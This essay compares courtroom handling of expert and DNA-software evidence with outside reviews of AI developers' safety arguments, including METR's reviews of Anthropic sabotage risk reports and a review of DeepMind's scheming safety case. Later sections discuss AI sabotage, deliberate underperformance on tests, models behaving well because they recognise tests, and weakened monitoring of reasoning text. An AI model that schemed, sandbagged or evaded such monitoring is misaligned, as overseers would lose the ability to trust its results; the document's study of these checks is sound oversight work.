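Judges promoted concurrent evidence partly to let experts behave like scientists rather than hired advocates. Edmond thinks they had an idealised picture of science. It resembles the norms that the sociologist Robert Merton described in 1942, according to which scientists are disinterested and treat every claim with organised scepticism. Edmond cites a study of NASA scientists from the early 1970s in which some of the most eminent were secretive, resented criticism, and clung to their own theories despite contrary evidence. If scientists behave like this among colleagues, sitting next to a colleague in court will not make them impartial. Edmond adds that opposing experts often sat in the courtroom during traditional trials, so the reform only seats them slightly closer together.

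The few yards matter more than he allows, because an expert in the public seats can't reply. When experts are questioned together, one who misstates a measurement risks immediate correction. But the format does little about an expert who always picks the defensible assumption that suits the client.

Downes had already defended the procedure without assuming that experts are disinterested. In his 2006 speech he said he didn't even mind hired guns, as long as their evidence was sustainable, because a judge needs to hear the competing views. He discussed a case in which two experts looked at the same X-ray. One said it obviously showed a radioactive substance in the patient's lungs, and the other saw only normal variation. If the court had appointed a single expert, the verdict would have depended on which one it chose. So Edmond's objection weakens Heerey's claim that the procedure makes experts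 less partisan, but not the claim that it helps a judge compare partisan experts. Edmond largely accepts the second claim, provided lawyers can still cross-examine vigorously.

He also predicts that lawyers who can't control what their experts say at the meeting will hire people who are unlikely to concede anything. The nineteenth-century judge George Jessel recalled a case from his time as a barrister in which the solicitor consulted 68 experts before finding one who supported the client. Joint questioning would have tested the 68th expert's opinion, but the court would still not have known about the other 67. A panel on AI could at least ask a developer how many evaluations it had commissioned and whether it had submitted all of them.

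Another objection is that agreement may hide a real dispute. Edmond imagines three neurosurgeons meeting in private. They may share an interest in protecting their profession, and by agreeing they can end the case, escape cross-examination and still collect most of their fees. Afterwards it is hard for anyone to find out why they agreed. The Civil Justice Council also warned that experts can appear to agree in joint reports when they don't, and suggested that judges consider letting lawyers question the experts after each topic. De Villiers found that clients did not generally seem unhappy with the joint reports, but this doesn't show that the agreements were correct.

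Confident speakers may also dominate. One English expert said that it was almost a case of "who dominates wins". Another, who knew his opponent, became more vocal as his opponent became less so. But De Villiers found that experts in Western Australia generally felt free to speak at the pre-hearing meetings and said that seniority didn't play a large role. Both accounts may be right, since a private meeting puts less pressure on a shy expert than a courtroom does. The English review recommended that judges alternate which expert answers first. Three quarters of the lawyers in its survey said that judges already did this, but only 39% of the experts agreed.

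Even a well-run session can mislead a judge about whom to believe. Edmond's example is a negligence case in which McClellan had to decide whether a doctor should have ordered a heart test. McClellan praised the experts' objectivity and thought they differed only because they honestly drew different conclusions from the same facts. One general practitioner impressed him by making reasonable concessions, while two others who did not always do so impressed him less. A willingness to concede is some evidence of fairness, but little evidence that the remaining opinion rests on good data. McClellan had more experience with the procedure than almost anyone. In another judge's court, a session "degenerated into an interdisciplinary brawl", and in a planning case the experts couldn't agree on what they had said at their own meetings.

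### Two evaluators disagree about one model

Suppose a developer's own evaluator reports that a new model broke into 8 of 40 practice computer networks (20%). An outside evaluator tests the same model on the same networks and reports that it broke into 24 (60%). The developer's evaluator gave the model a short standard prompt, basic tools and one attempt at each network. The outside evaluator used a prompt written by a professional security tester, added specialised hacking software, and counted a network as broken into if any of ten attempts succeeded.

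In a traditional hearing, each side would spend a day attacking the other's number. Under the Australian procedure, the two evaluators would first meet without lawyers or managers and compare their logs. They might also agree to run one more test, with the outside evaluator's tools but the developer's prompt. Their joint report could look like this:

| Issue | Agreed | Disputed, and why |
|---|---|---|
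| Model | Both tested the same version with its safeguards switched off. | Nothing. |
| Tools | On the first attempt, with the developer's prompt, the model broke into 8 networks with basic tools and 12 with specialised ones. The difference could be luck. | The developer's evaluator says that few attackers would have these tools. The outside evaluator says that anyone could assemble them from free software. |
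| Prompt | With the specialised tools, the outside evaluator's prompt raised first-attempt successes from 12 to 14. This could also be luck. | Nothing. |
| Attempts | With the outside evaluator's prompt and tools, the model broke into 14 networks on the first attempt and 24 within ten. | The developer's evaluator counts only the first attempt because a failed one would alert the defenders. The outside evaluator thinks that most companies would not notice. |
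| Networks | The 40 practice networks resemble those of small companies. | Nothing. |

The two results differed by 16 networks, and the extra attempts account for ten of them. A panel that had read only the original reports might have spent its time on the prompts, which made the least difference.

The panel should ask both evaluators three questions, alternating who answers first and starting with, "If you accepted the other side's tools and number of attempts, would you accept its result?" If both say yes, they agree about what the model can do but disagree about what attackers can do, much like the two experts who were asking different questions about the family home. The panel can then publish both rates, each with its conditions.

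It should then ask, "How often would a failed attempt alert the defenders, and how do you know?" This is the main factual dispute, and the evaluators may already have some evidence. If the practice networks had alarms, the evaluators can check the logs to see how many failed attempts set them off. Evidence from real companies would be better, because a small company may have no one watching the alarms.

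The last question is, "Which of the points you agree on has neither of you checked?" It is meant to catch false agreement, and the row about the networks is the most suspect in the table. Suppose both evaluators took the networks from the same public collection, and solutions were already online when the developer trained the model. The model might then have memorized the solutions, and both success rates would be too high. The outside evaluator has little reason to bring this up, because it would weaken the more alarming result. The developer would benefit from a lower rate, but might have to reveal what was in its training data to prove it.

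A panel of generalists could easily miss this. The Western Australian tribunal often seats a builder, doctor or engineer beside the lawyers on its panels, and 91% of the experts De Villiers interviewed saw this as positive. The tribunal has to put the specialist's knowledge to the parties and let them respond before relying on it. A security specialist on an AI panel could ask when the solutions appeared online and when the developer collected its training data.

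The example is easier than many real disputes because it assumes that both evaluators can see all the logs. In a real dispute, an outside evaluator might have only two weeks with a model that the company's staff had worked on for months. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal often refused to use joint questioning when the experts were unequal, so their good results are weak evidence that it would work in such a hearing. Before using the procedure, an AI panel would have to give the outside evaluator enough time and access to challenge what the developer's staff say.

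## Court hearings on DNA analysis software

The example of the two evaluators assumed that both could see everything. American courts have had to decide what critics may see of the software that prosecutors use to interpret DNA, and whether to trust a program when its critics have seen little of it. Few automated systems have been debated more fully by opposing experts. In late 2024 a New Jersey judge heard twelve experts over twelve days on one program. Two of the defence's experts had inspected its source code.

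### What the software calculates

A laboratory copies a sample's DNA at 15 to 24 places in the genome. At each place a person has two variants, one from each parent. A machine shows the variants as peaks on a graph, and more DNA makes a taller peak. When a sample contains DNA from three or more people, peaks overlap, small ones disappear and the copying adds false ones, so an analyst usually can't tell who contributed which variants.

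Probabilistic genotyping software tries out possible contributors and scores how well each would explain the peaks. Suppose a victim has variants 12 and 14 at one place, and the graph also shows a small peak at 15. The second person might have 14 and 15, 12 and 15, or two copies of 15. Suppose the peak heights give these pairs scores of 5, 3 and 2, and that 2%, 2% and 1% of people have them. Everyone else scores 0. A random person's average score is then 0.02 × 5 + 0.02 × 3 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.18. A defendant with 14 and 15 scores 5, about 28 times as much. That figure is the likelihood ratio:

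$$LR = \frac{P(\text{peaks} \mid \text{the defendant contributed})}{P(\text{peaks} \mid \text{an unrelated person contributed instead})}$$

The program multiplies the ratios from different places, so four places like this one would give a ratio of about 600,000. Real programs must also estimate how much DNA each person left and how far it has decayed. They search at random through huge numbers of explanations and spend most of their time on those that fit best. STRmix, the program most American laboratories use, runs eight such searches at once and alerts the analyst if their results disagree.

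The probability that the defendant contributed depends on the other evidence as well as the ratio. If a million people were equally likely to have left the DNA before the test, a ratio of 10,000 gives only about a 1% chance that it came from the defendant. The judges in all three cases below confused the ratio with this probability at least once, describing it as how much more likely it was that the defendant contributed than that someone else did. The New Jersey judge made the mistake after twelve days of evidence, so a long hearing does not necessarily close the expertise gap.

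Like modern AI models, these programs do more calculations than anyone can follow, their owners restrict access to the code, and their results depend on the version and on choices the user makes, such as how many contributors to assume. But people wrote the programs' equations, and Steven Myers, a forensic scientist in California, has reproduced every STRmix calculation for individual samples in Excel. A language model's behaviour comes mostly from billions of numbers set during training, so a reviewer learns much less from its source code. Laboratories can also check the DNA programs' answers on mixtures of DNA from known people. An AI panel can do a similar check for a practice break-in, but not for a catastrophe that has never happened.

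### Two tests for scientific evidence

American judges screen scientific evidence before a jury hears it. Under the Frye test, named after a 1923 federal case, the judge asks whether the relevant scientists generally accept the method. Under Daubert, a 1993 US Supreme Court decision, the judge examines the method's reliability more directly by asking whether anyone has tested it, how often it errs, whether other scientists have reviewed it and what standards govern its use. General acceptance still counts but isn't essential. New York uses Frye, as New Jersey did until 2023, when it adopted a test like Daubert's for criminal cases.

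### Wakefield: admission without the code

In 2010 someone strangled a man in his apartment in New York State with the cord of a guitar amplifier. The state police laboratory ignored peaks in the DNA data that fell below a set height, which left too little data to say much about the suspect, John Wakefield. It calculated that about 1 person in 1,088 could have contributed to the DNA on the back of the victim's collar, and it had no figure for the cord. Prosecutors sent the same data to Cybergenetics, whose program TrueAllele also uses the low peaks. TrueAllele gave a likelihood ratio of 170 quintillion for the collar and 5.88 billion for the cord, according to the state's chief judge, Janet DiFiore, in *The People v. John Wakefield*, though a concurring opinion reports that the jury heard 300 million for the cord.

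At the Frye hearing in 2014, the prosecution called Mark Perlin, who founded Cybergenetics and led TrueAllele's development, and two scientists from the police laboratory. The defence called no witnesses. It had about 1,500 pages of documents but not the program's 170,000 lines of code, which Perlin said were a trade secret. It had earlier filed a statement from Ranajit Chakraborty, a member of the state's DNA subcommittee when it approved TrueAllele in 2011. He said the subcommittee had seen no evidence on certain complex mixtures, and that nobody could meaningfully validate the program without its code. Chakraborty didn't testify, so the judge never heard him and Perlin answer each other.

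The main dispute was about who had tested TrueAllele. Perlin had taken part in most of its roughly 25 validation studies. The police laboratory had run two of its own, using mixtures of DNA from up to four people. TrueAllele distinguished the donors from staff members whose DNA was not in the mixtures. Results varied more when the sample contained less than 15.6 trillionths of a gram of DNA.

New York's highest court upheld the conviction in 2022. DiFiore wrote that forensic scientists accepted the method and that tests on known samples had shown it worked, so the defence didn't need the code to contest acceptance. She also faulted Wakefield's lawyers for never asking the trial judge for the code with a specific explanation of why they needed it. They had argued that the program was Wakefield's real accuser and that he had a right to confront it. She replied that nobody can cross-examine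 source code, and that Perlin had been available to answer questions.

Judge Jenny Rivera thought admitting the results was a mistake. Perlin had conducted or joined all nine validation studies in evidence, and she did not think scientists could accept a particular program before independent experts had seen how it produced its results. She noted that his team had made no effort to keep old versions and only one of his published studies identified the version tested. Without a record of versions, nobody can tell which validation results apply to the version used in a given case. AI evaluators face the same problem when a developer updates a model.

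Rivera still voted to uphold the conviction because the other evidence was overwhelming. Three witnesses said that Wakefield had admitted the killing. Even the defence's expert at trial agreed that his DNA was on the collar and the cord, though he suggested it might have got there indirectly. Most of the samples were also simple mixtures of two people, one of them the victim, so Chakraborty's doubts about complex mixtures mattered less here.

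### Pickett: access under a protective order

Perlin soon faced better-prepared opponents in the case of Corey Pickett, whom Jersey City police had arrested after a fatal shooting in 2017. TrueAllele linked Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask, and Perlin testified for two days at a Frye hearing. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for TrueAllele's code and the records of how Cybergenetics had developed and tested it. Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer who had reviewed the code of two other DNA programs, explained in a written declaration why he needed this material. Perlin opposed the request in a 78-paragraph declaration, and the trial judge denied the request.

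Three judges of the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). They reasoned that TrueAllele combines several sciences, including computer science, so forensic scientists alone could not establish its general acceptance. President Obama's science advisers had recommended in 2016 that independent researchers check whether such methods are valid and whether the software carries them out correctly, but nobody had done the second check for TrueAllele.

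To obtain code in New Jersey, a defendant has to show a particular need for it. The judge considers whether the request has a rational basis (including expert support), how specific the request is, how the court can protect the company's secrets, and anything else particular to the case. A protective order then restricts what reviewers may do with the code. The judges pointed out that trade-secret law exists to stop competitors from stealing a product, not to keep evidence from a defendant. The New Jersey Attorney General asked the state's Supreme Court to intervene, complaining that lawyers were already citing the decision to demand code for other kinds of evidence.

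The two courts disagreed mainly about who counts as a relevant scientist. This choice is very important under Frye, because a judge who consults only a tool's users will usually find that they accept it. The same would happen if an AI panel asked only developers whether an evaluation method was sound. But Pickett's lawyers had also given the court an expert's reasons for wanting specific material, whereas Wakefield's lawyers made a general demand and didn't follow it up. The decision in Pickett granted access and left open whether TrueAllele was reliable.

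### Caneiro: twelve days on STRmix

In November 2018 someone killed Paul Caneiro's brother, sister-in-law, niece and nephew in Colts Neck, New Jersey, and prosecutors charged Caneiro. Bode Technology, a private laboratory, analysed 13 items with version 2.5.11 of STRmix, and the state police later used version 2.8.0 on two samples. The trial judge at first planned a hearing on the older version only, but in March 2024 the state's Supreme Court ordered a hearing on both.

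The prosecution's leading witness was John Buckleton, a New Zealand government scientist who helped to create STRmix. Michael Coble, a geneticist who had tried an early version and later published with Buckleton, supported him, as did five scientists from laboratories that use the program. Lemieux (2025), in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, assessed the defence's five experts one by one:

| Defence expert | What he examined | Main criticism | Weight the judge gave |
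|---|---|---|---|
| Karl Reich, head of a DNA laboratory | Case files and validation records; he had never run STRmix | It reads too much into poor data | Not significant, because he sends clients to Bode for STRmix analysis |
| Mats Heimdahl, computer scientist | The document setting out what STRmix should do | The developers wrote that document after the program | Minimal |
| Nathaniel Adams, systems engineer | Code of version 2.5.11, which he couldn't get to run | Nobody independent had verified the program | Minimal |
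| Paul Martin, computer scientist | Code of both versions, only parts of it in detail | Missing tests, especially in the older version | Significant, though he found the review superficial |
| Keith Inman, forensic scientist | Bode's summary and the state police's raw data, which he hadn't finished analysing | The laboratories had not tested enough mixtures from relatives | Moderate |

Inman's criticism was central to the case because relatives share many variants. In the earlier example, the ratio for a defendant with variants 14 and 15 was 28 when the alternative suspect was a random person. A full brother has at least a one in four chance of inheriting the same pair, so the ratio is at most 4 if he is the alternative suspect. Inman said that comparing an innocent person with a mixture containing a father's and a sister's DNA could overstate the evidence against that person. Buckleton replied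 that STRmix can account for family relationships and handled two related contributors without difficulty. Coble thought that ignoring the relationship made the results more cautious for mixtures containing siblings. He and Inman may have had different people in mind, since a method can understate the evidence against a true contributor and overstate it against an innocent relative. Joint questioning could have established whether they disagreed, but they testified almost three weeks apart.

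Christopher Godin, one of Caneiro's defense lawyers, had trained on STRmix. He reran one of Bode's samples in court while the Bode analyst Danielle Reed confirmed each step. Reed had originally excluded a member of the family from that sample. Godin's run gave the same person a ratio of 9,730, which was below the level at which Bode reports a result but pointed towards inclusion. Reed said that she was "freaking out" about a possible mistake. After a break, she explained that Bode had since adopted a more cautious rule and would no longer exclude the person. Lemieux found that her hesitation had not damaged her credibility. The exchange showed how much a laboratory's own rules can affect the result, which nobody could have learned from the source code.

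Lemieux admitted the DNA evidence from both versions in March 2025. He found that STRmix met the forensic community's standards, that scientists had tested, reviewed and accepted it, and that both laboratories had used it properly. He relied heavily on a 2018 study that combined validation data from 31 laboratories. The study was written in response to the president's science advisers, who had provisionally recommended using such software only for mixtures of up to three people in which the smaller contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. In some of the samples in Caneiro's case, a contributor supplied less than 5%. Critics objected that STRmix's developers had helped write the study. Coble replied that working laboratories have little time to publish, and that journals reject routine validation studies because they aren't new. This may well explain why independent papers are scarce,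 but it doesn't resolve the concern about the developers' involvement in the existing ones.

No higher court appears to have reviewed the STRmix ruling. A jury convicted Caneiro in February 2026, and Lemieux gave him four consecutive life terms, according to New Jersey 101.5's *Judge sentences emotionless Paul Caneiro to 4 life terms*. The complaints described in Court TV's *Paul Caneiro blames guilty verdict on 'hostile' and 'frustrated' judge* (2026) concern the judge's manner and the prosecutors' closing arguments. However, the state's Supreme Court has been willing to reconsider older methods. In a burglary case described in Criminal Legal News' *New Jersey Supreme Court Orders Plenary Hearing Before Special Adjudicator*, the court held that a century of judicial acceptance was not enough to establish that fingerprint evidence is reliable.

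### Did reading the code find errors that mattered?

In Pickett, the New Jersey Appellate Division gave three examples of faults found in forensic software. Outside reviewers had found significant errors in the code of a breathalyser. In 2017 a review found that FST, a DNA program that New York City's medical examiner had used in thousands of prosecutions, was unreliable and did not work as intended. The court also wrote that analysts discovered errors in STRmix, another DNA program, in 2015, after its developers had to reveal the code, and that these errors had produced misleading results and substantially affected the program's reliability.

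Buckleton disputed this account of STRmix. His team publishes a list of coding errors, but he testified that people had found all of them by using the program, not by reading the code. He said the errors had only minor effects on the ratio and he knew of no criminal case they had affected. Coble also knew of no error found just by reading the code. Lemieux accepted their evidence. He also criticised Heimdahl, who had co-signed a brief to the court in Pickett, for repeating newspaper claims about past software errors. Cross-examination showed that two of these claims were inaccurate.

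Both sides agree that STRmix has had errors, but they disagree about who found them and how much they mattered. The experts could have resolved much of this in a joint report listing, for each error, who found it and how, which versions contained it, how many cases laboratories had to recalculate, and the largest change in any ratio. Without such a report, Buckleton's account deserves some caution, because he helped create the program and Lemieux himself did not treat the published list as complete. Even if Buckleton is right, his account concerns only STRmix and does not affect the example of FST.

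The prosecution also argued that the defence's reviewers had found no bugs. This is weak evidence that there were none, because Adams had three days and never got the program to run. Martin said he had "surfed" across the code to judge its general quality and had not been looking for bugs.

### Can a hostile review replace independent verification?

The defence argued that it can't. It wanted STRmix to meet a voluntary engineering standard, IEEE 1012, which at its strictest requires testers who are separate from the programmers, report to different managers and have a budget that the developer doesn't control. Buckleton said that his organisation used separate teams, and that its staff were civil servants on fixed salaries. Fixed salaries reduce a tester's motive to please the boss, but they leave the developer in control of the testing budget. Adams rejected partial compliance ("You comply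 or you don't"), though he acknowledged that STRmix came closer to the standard than any rival program.

Lemieux held that the strictest requirements are for systems such as aircraft controls, which can kill before anyone has time to intervene, whereas STRmix only produces evidence, which an expert explains, a lawyer challenges and a jury weighs. This argument works only for errors that somebody notices. If a fault turned a ratio of a thousand into a million, the result would look normal, and nobody in the courtroom would have a reason to question it.

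Tests on known mixtures should reveal faults that occur often but may miss one that needs an unusual combination of conditions. Martin, for example, found that version 2.5.11 lacked a safeguard, present in 2.8.0, against numbers too large for the space the program allots them. Systematic checking is better suited to finding such faults than a few days of reading by someone preparing for trial. Myers recalculated everything in Excel and found three errors.

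The defence overstated its case when it claimed that a program without formal verification can never be reliable. If laboratories run thousands of known mixtures and the program almost never implicates the wrong person, that is strong evidence of reliability, regardless of the developers' paperwork. But that evidence comes from testing, and the hearing added little to it. A panel evaluating an AI system shouldn't treat a developer's success in a hostile hearing as a substitute for tests that outsiders have designed and run.

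### Should critics have to run the software?

Lemieux repeatedly faulted the defence's experts for not examining STRmix thoroughly. Heimdahl had compared the program to a car so badly designed that he didn't need to test-drive it. If he meant that STRmix gives wrong answers, the judge was right to want more evidence, because a badly documented program can still calculate correctly. But other criticisms didn't depend on running the program, and successful runs would not have answered them. Inman could tell from a laboratory's records whether it had tested mixtures from relatives, and Adams could tell from the developers' records whether anyone independent had verified the code.

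Before discounting a critic, a panel also needs to know why the critic didn't run the system. Adams said he had asked the developers' lawyer for help, but Lemieux found that he had not, and the developers learned of his difficulties from his report eight months later. Martin had difficulties too, but he asked the developers for help and they solved them. Lemieux therefore had good reason to give Adams less weight. Martin's review was shallow because the defence hadn't hired him to do more. Inman had received the state police's data about six months before he testified and wanted at least six more months to finish.

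Lemieux also applied the rule inconsistently. Martin only read the code, yet Lemieux gave his opinion significant weight, apparently because Martin was candid and called the code well written. Buckleton's readiness to accept criticism also impressed Lemieux, much as experts' concessions had impressed McClellan in Australia.

Running the system matters more for an AI model than it did for STRmix, because reading a model's code reveals so little. Godin's demonstration suggests that the panel should let each side rerun a disputed test at the hearing, on the exact version at issue, while the other side's expert confirms the settings. Critics would need a working copy and technical help well beforehand. Critics who then declined to use them could fairly expect to lose credibility.

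### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

In Wakefield, Pickett and Caneiro, an expert was there to answer questions about the software. In August 2025, the federal courts' rule-makers published a proposed Rule 707 for machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. Such evidence would have had to meet the requirements that Rule 702, the federal rule based on Daubert, sets for expert testimony. It would have had to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. The proposal exempted "the output of simple scientific instruments".

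Some critics thought the rule unnecessary because judges could already exclude unreliable evidence. Others found "machine-generated" and "simple" too vague. A more serious objection was that a recognised way to leave out the expert might encourage parties to do so. The drafters said they did not intend this. But if no expert testifies, the opponent cannot ask the kind of questions that Godin put to Reed. The proposal also gave the opponent no new right to inspect or run the software, which was the main issue in Pickett.

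In May 2026 the rule-makers decided not to advance the proposal, so it is not part of the Federal Rules. Federal judges still apply Rule 702 when an expert presents a program's results. When no expert does, they can apply an older rule that lets a party authenticate evidence by showing that the process or system behind it produces an accurate result.

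## Outside reviewers and developers' safety arguments at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Outsiders who examine an AI developer's safety argument usually can't rely on a court to compel disclosure, so the developer largely decides what they see. In a criminal case, by contrast, a judge can order a software company to show its code to the defence. Between October 2025 and May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published reviews of three safety arguments by Anthropic. A separate six-person team reviewed one by Google DeepMind. Both groups worked mostly in writing, and no panel heard the two sides or ruled on who was right.

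A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its writers divide a main claim into smaller claims until each one rests on something like a test result. A defeater is a specific doubt that, if unresolved, undermines a step in the argument. Suppose a developer argues that a model can't break into company networks because it failed on 40 practice networks. One defeater is that the testers gave the model no hacking tools. This makes the 40 failures weak evidence of safety, though it doesn't show that the model is dangerous. The developer can repeat the test with tools, or narrow the claim to a model without them.

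Anthropic calls its documents risk reports. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company was describing how much risk it thought there was, not arguing that the risk fell below a limit set in advance. Reviewers can still look for defeaters in a risk report, because it too reaches its conclusion through a chain of claims.

### How METR questioned Anthropic

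In its first report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. It sent METR a draft on 20 August 2025, in full and with its planned redactions. Members of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team were also reviewing the report, and the company soon sent METR a draft of their review.

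METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR wrote down the assumptions its assessment would depend on and asked Anthropic whether it could confirm each one, and why. These covered, for example, whether the model had ever deliberately done badly on a test and whether it had unusual abilities that METR didn't know about. METR asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers so that anyone who knew better could object. It also asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, to check whether their accounts matched. Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is a weak check on a company of that size.

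The written questions achieved more. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic relies partly on that text to notice misbehaviour. If training rewards or penalises what a model writes there, the text may become a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A witness at a live hearing would probably have given the same wrong answer in good faith, even under oath, because Anthropic had to investigate before it knew the right one.

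METR sorted its objections by severity. A significant issue raised real doubt about a claim but did not overturn the report's main conclusion, while a critical issue would have made METR reject that conclusion. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version listed nine minor and three significant ones. The drop partly reflects Anthropic's revisions, though METR also added some new issues between the two versions. METR found no critical issues, and both it and the internal team accepted that the risk was very low.

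Anthropic did not accept every criticism. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that the team believed more time and discussion could have settled some of its disagreements with the reviewers, but chose to publish without waiting for consensus. Their announcement doesn't say which disagreements these were, so readers can't easily tell which objections Anthropic rejects and which it accepts but has not yet acted on. A joint report of the Australian kind would have listed the two kinds of objection separately.

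The second review, of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, went faster. METR began on 11 February 2026, asked about more than two dozen points, and sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. METR then published two reviews, one of the original report and one of the revision. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the revisions let METR drop two significant issues and six minor ones. Because METR published both reviews, readers can see what the original report lacked. METR recommends reading the review of the original.

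METR also marked objections that it had withdrawn because of private information from Anthropic. For example, METR asked why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models did, and dropped the point after Anthropic gave an explanation that has not been made public. In another exchange, Anthropic disclosed that methodological problems in one of its experiments had probably made a worrying score too high. This left METR slightly less worried about the score but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults.

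METR again agreed with the main conclusion, that the risk was very low but not negligible. It mostly questioned whether Opus 4.6 had behaved well in test scenarios because it recognised them as tests, and how Anthropic knew the limits of what the model could do. Anthropic had judged those limits mainly from a small survey of its own staff.

### The survey of 16 employees

The same survey was central to the third review, published in May 2026. It covers one section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February, on the danger that AI could automate scientific research and so speed up the development of weapons or of AI itself. Anthropic's argument went roughly like this:

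1. Opus 4.6 is not close to being able to fully automate AI research.
2. AI research is an early indicator for other fields, so a model that can't automate it probably can't automate other dangerous research either.
3. The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field is therefore very low.

Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests for the first step that the results were no longer very informative. So the company asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Eleven said this was unlikely, three thought it was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the last five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It then reported that none of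 the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several faults in this evidence. The worst was probably in the answer options. The lowest option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 45%. Suppose eleven people put the chance at 2% and the other five, after Anthropic contacted them, put it at 40%. The average would be almost 14%, and Anthropic could still truthfully say that everyone had chosen the lowest option. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

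Anthropic also followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. METR worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had seen only summaries of the conversations, but nothing in them suggested strong pressure, and it rated this a minor issue. I think the selective follow-up is a bigger problem than the pressure.

If five of 16 people misread the question or changed their minds when asked about it, some of the other 11, whom nobody asked, might have done the same.

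One of the five never answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted them among those who thought the model fell short. The person may have believed that, but they hadn't said so. The accurate summary was that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one gave no direct answer. One missing answer barely changes the numbers, but METR rated it significant. That was reasonable, because Anthropic had reported a unanimous result and this person's first response had suggested the opposite.

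The survey's wording also had smaller problems. Its title named the capability level that Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and the key question sat under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR's earlier experiments with software developers had also made it doubt that people can judge how AI affects their own work, especially with a model they haven't used for long.

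Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in the argument. Research could speed up enormously without full automation if AI systems ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction. METR thought the second step, from AI research to other fields, was probably right, but Anthropic hadn't argued for it explicitly, and METR lacked the expertise in biological weapons and cybersecurity to do so itself.

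On 27 April METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review, as it had in March. The updated version assumed that Anthropic would correct the sentence about the missing answer and add the word "modest", which it had left out when describing the improvements in the question. METR therefore removed one significant and one minor issue, and rated the presentation of the evidence as sufficient. But these corrections only changed how Anthropic described the survey, which still had 16 respondents and the same answer options. METR called the evidence inadequate in both versions.

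METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. METR (2026) says it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 persuaded it, along with months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. Material that Anthropic sent privately, including examples of the model's mistakes, also helped but was not enough on its own.

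METR can agree that the risk is very low and still find the evidence inadequate, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. But this verdict is easy to misuse, since Anthropic could accurately quote only the first finding and a critic only the second. A panel should rule separately on whether the claim is true and whether the developer has shown it.

The distinction matters most before a release. METR could cite months of uneventful public use only because Anthropic had already released the model. That evidence could not have supported the decision to release it, which would have had to rely much more on the survey.

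### Six reviewers and a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer didn't intend. DeepMind claimed that a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, roughly an understanding of what it is and its circumstances. It used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. The conclusion follows if both claims are true.

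In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) set out to learn how much an outside team could discover with little help from the developer. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, about four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

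Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and noted their concerns, so that the first person to speak wouldn't shape what everyone else noticed. METR's reviews were less independent. In 2025, it received the internal team's draft review soon after starting its own, so readers can't be sure that METR independently found the criticisms that appear in both.

Two members of the team then examined every step of the argument. Each took one branch, listed its defeaters, and criticised the other's list. They linked each defeater to the step it could undermine. This is more useful to a developer than a general complaint because it shows which claims are in doubt and what would have to change for them to hold.

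The reviewers also looked for counter-examples. DeepMind had reasoned that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do, so a model under similar oversight would need the same skill. The reviewers cited two accidents as cases of severe harm in which nobody had to hide anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

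How much these examples weaken the safety case depends on the meaning of "severe harm", which the safety case didn't define. The reviewers chose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. CrowdStrike meets it, but Knight Capital, which they call an especially clear case, falls well short. Elsewhere DeepMind had described severe harm as serious enough to "significantly harm humanity", and by that standard it could plausibly dismiss both examples. It could also reply that its argument was about deliberate harm, not accidents. The reviewers would answer that a single bad change caused the damage and would have done the same if someone had made it on purpose. This is a good answer, but it doesn't establish how much skill someone would need to get a deliberately harmful change approved.

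DeepMind labelled its evidence for this premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees. This criticism does not depend on how severe harm is defined.

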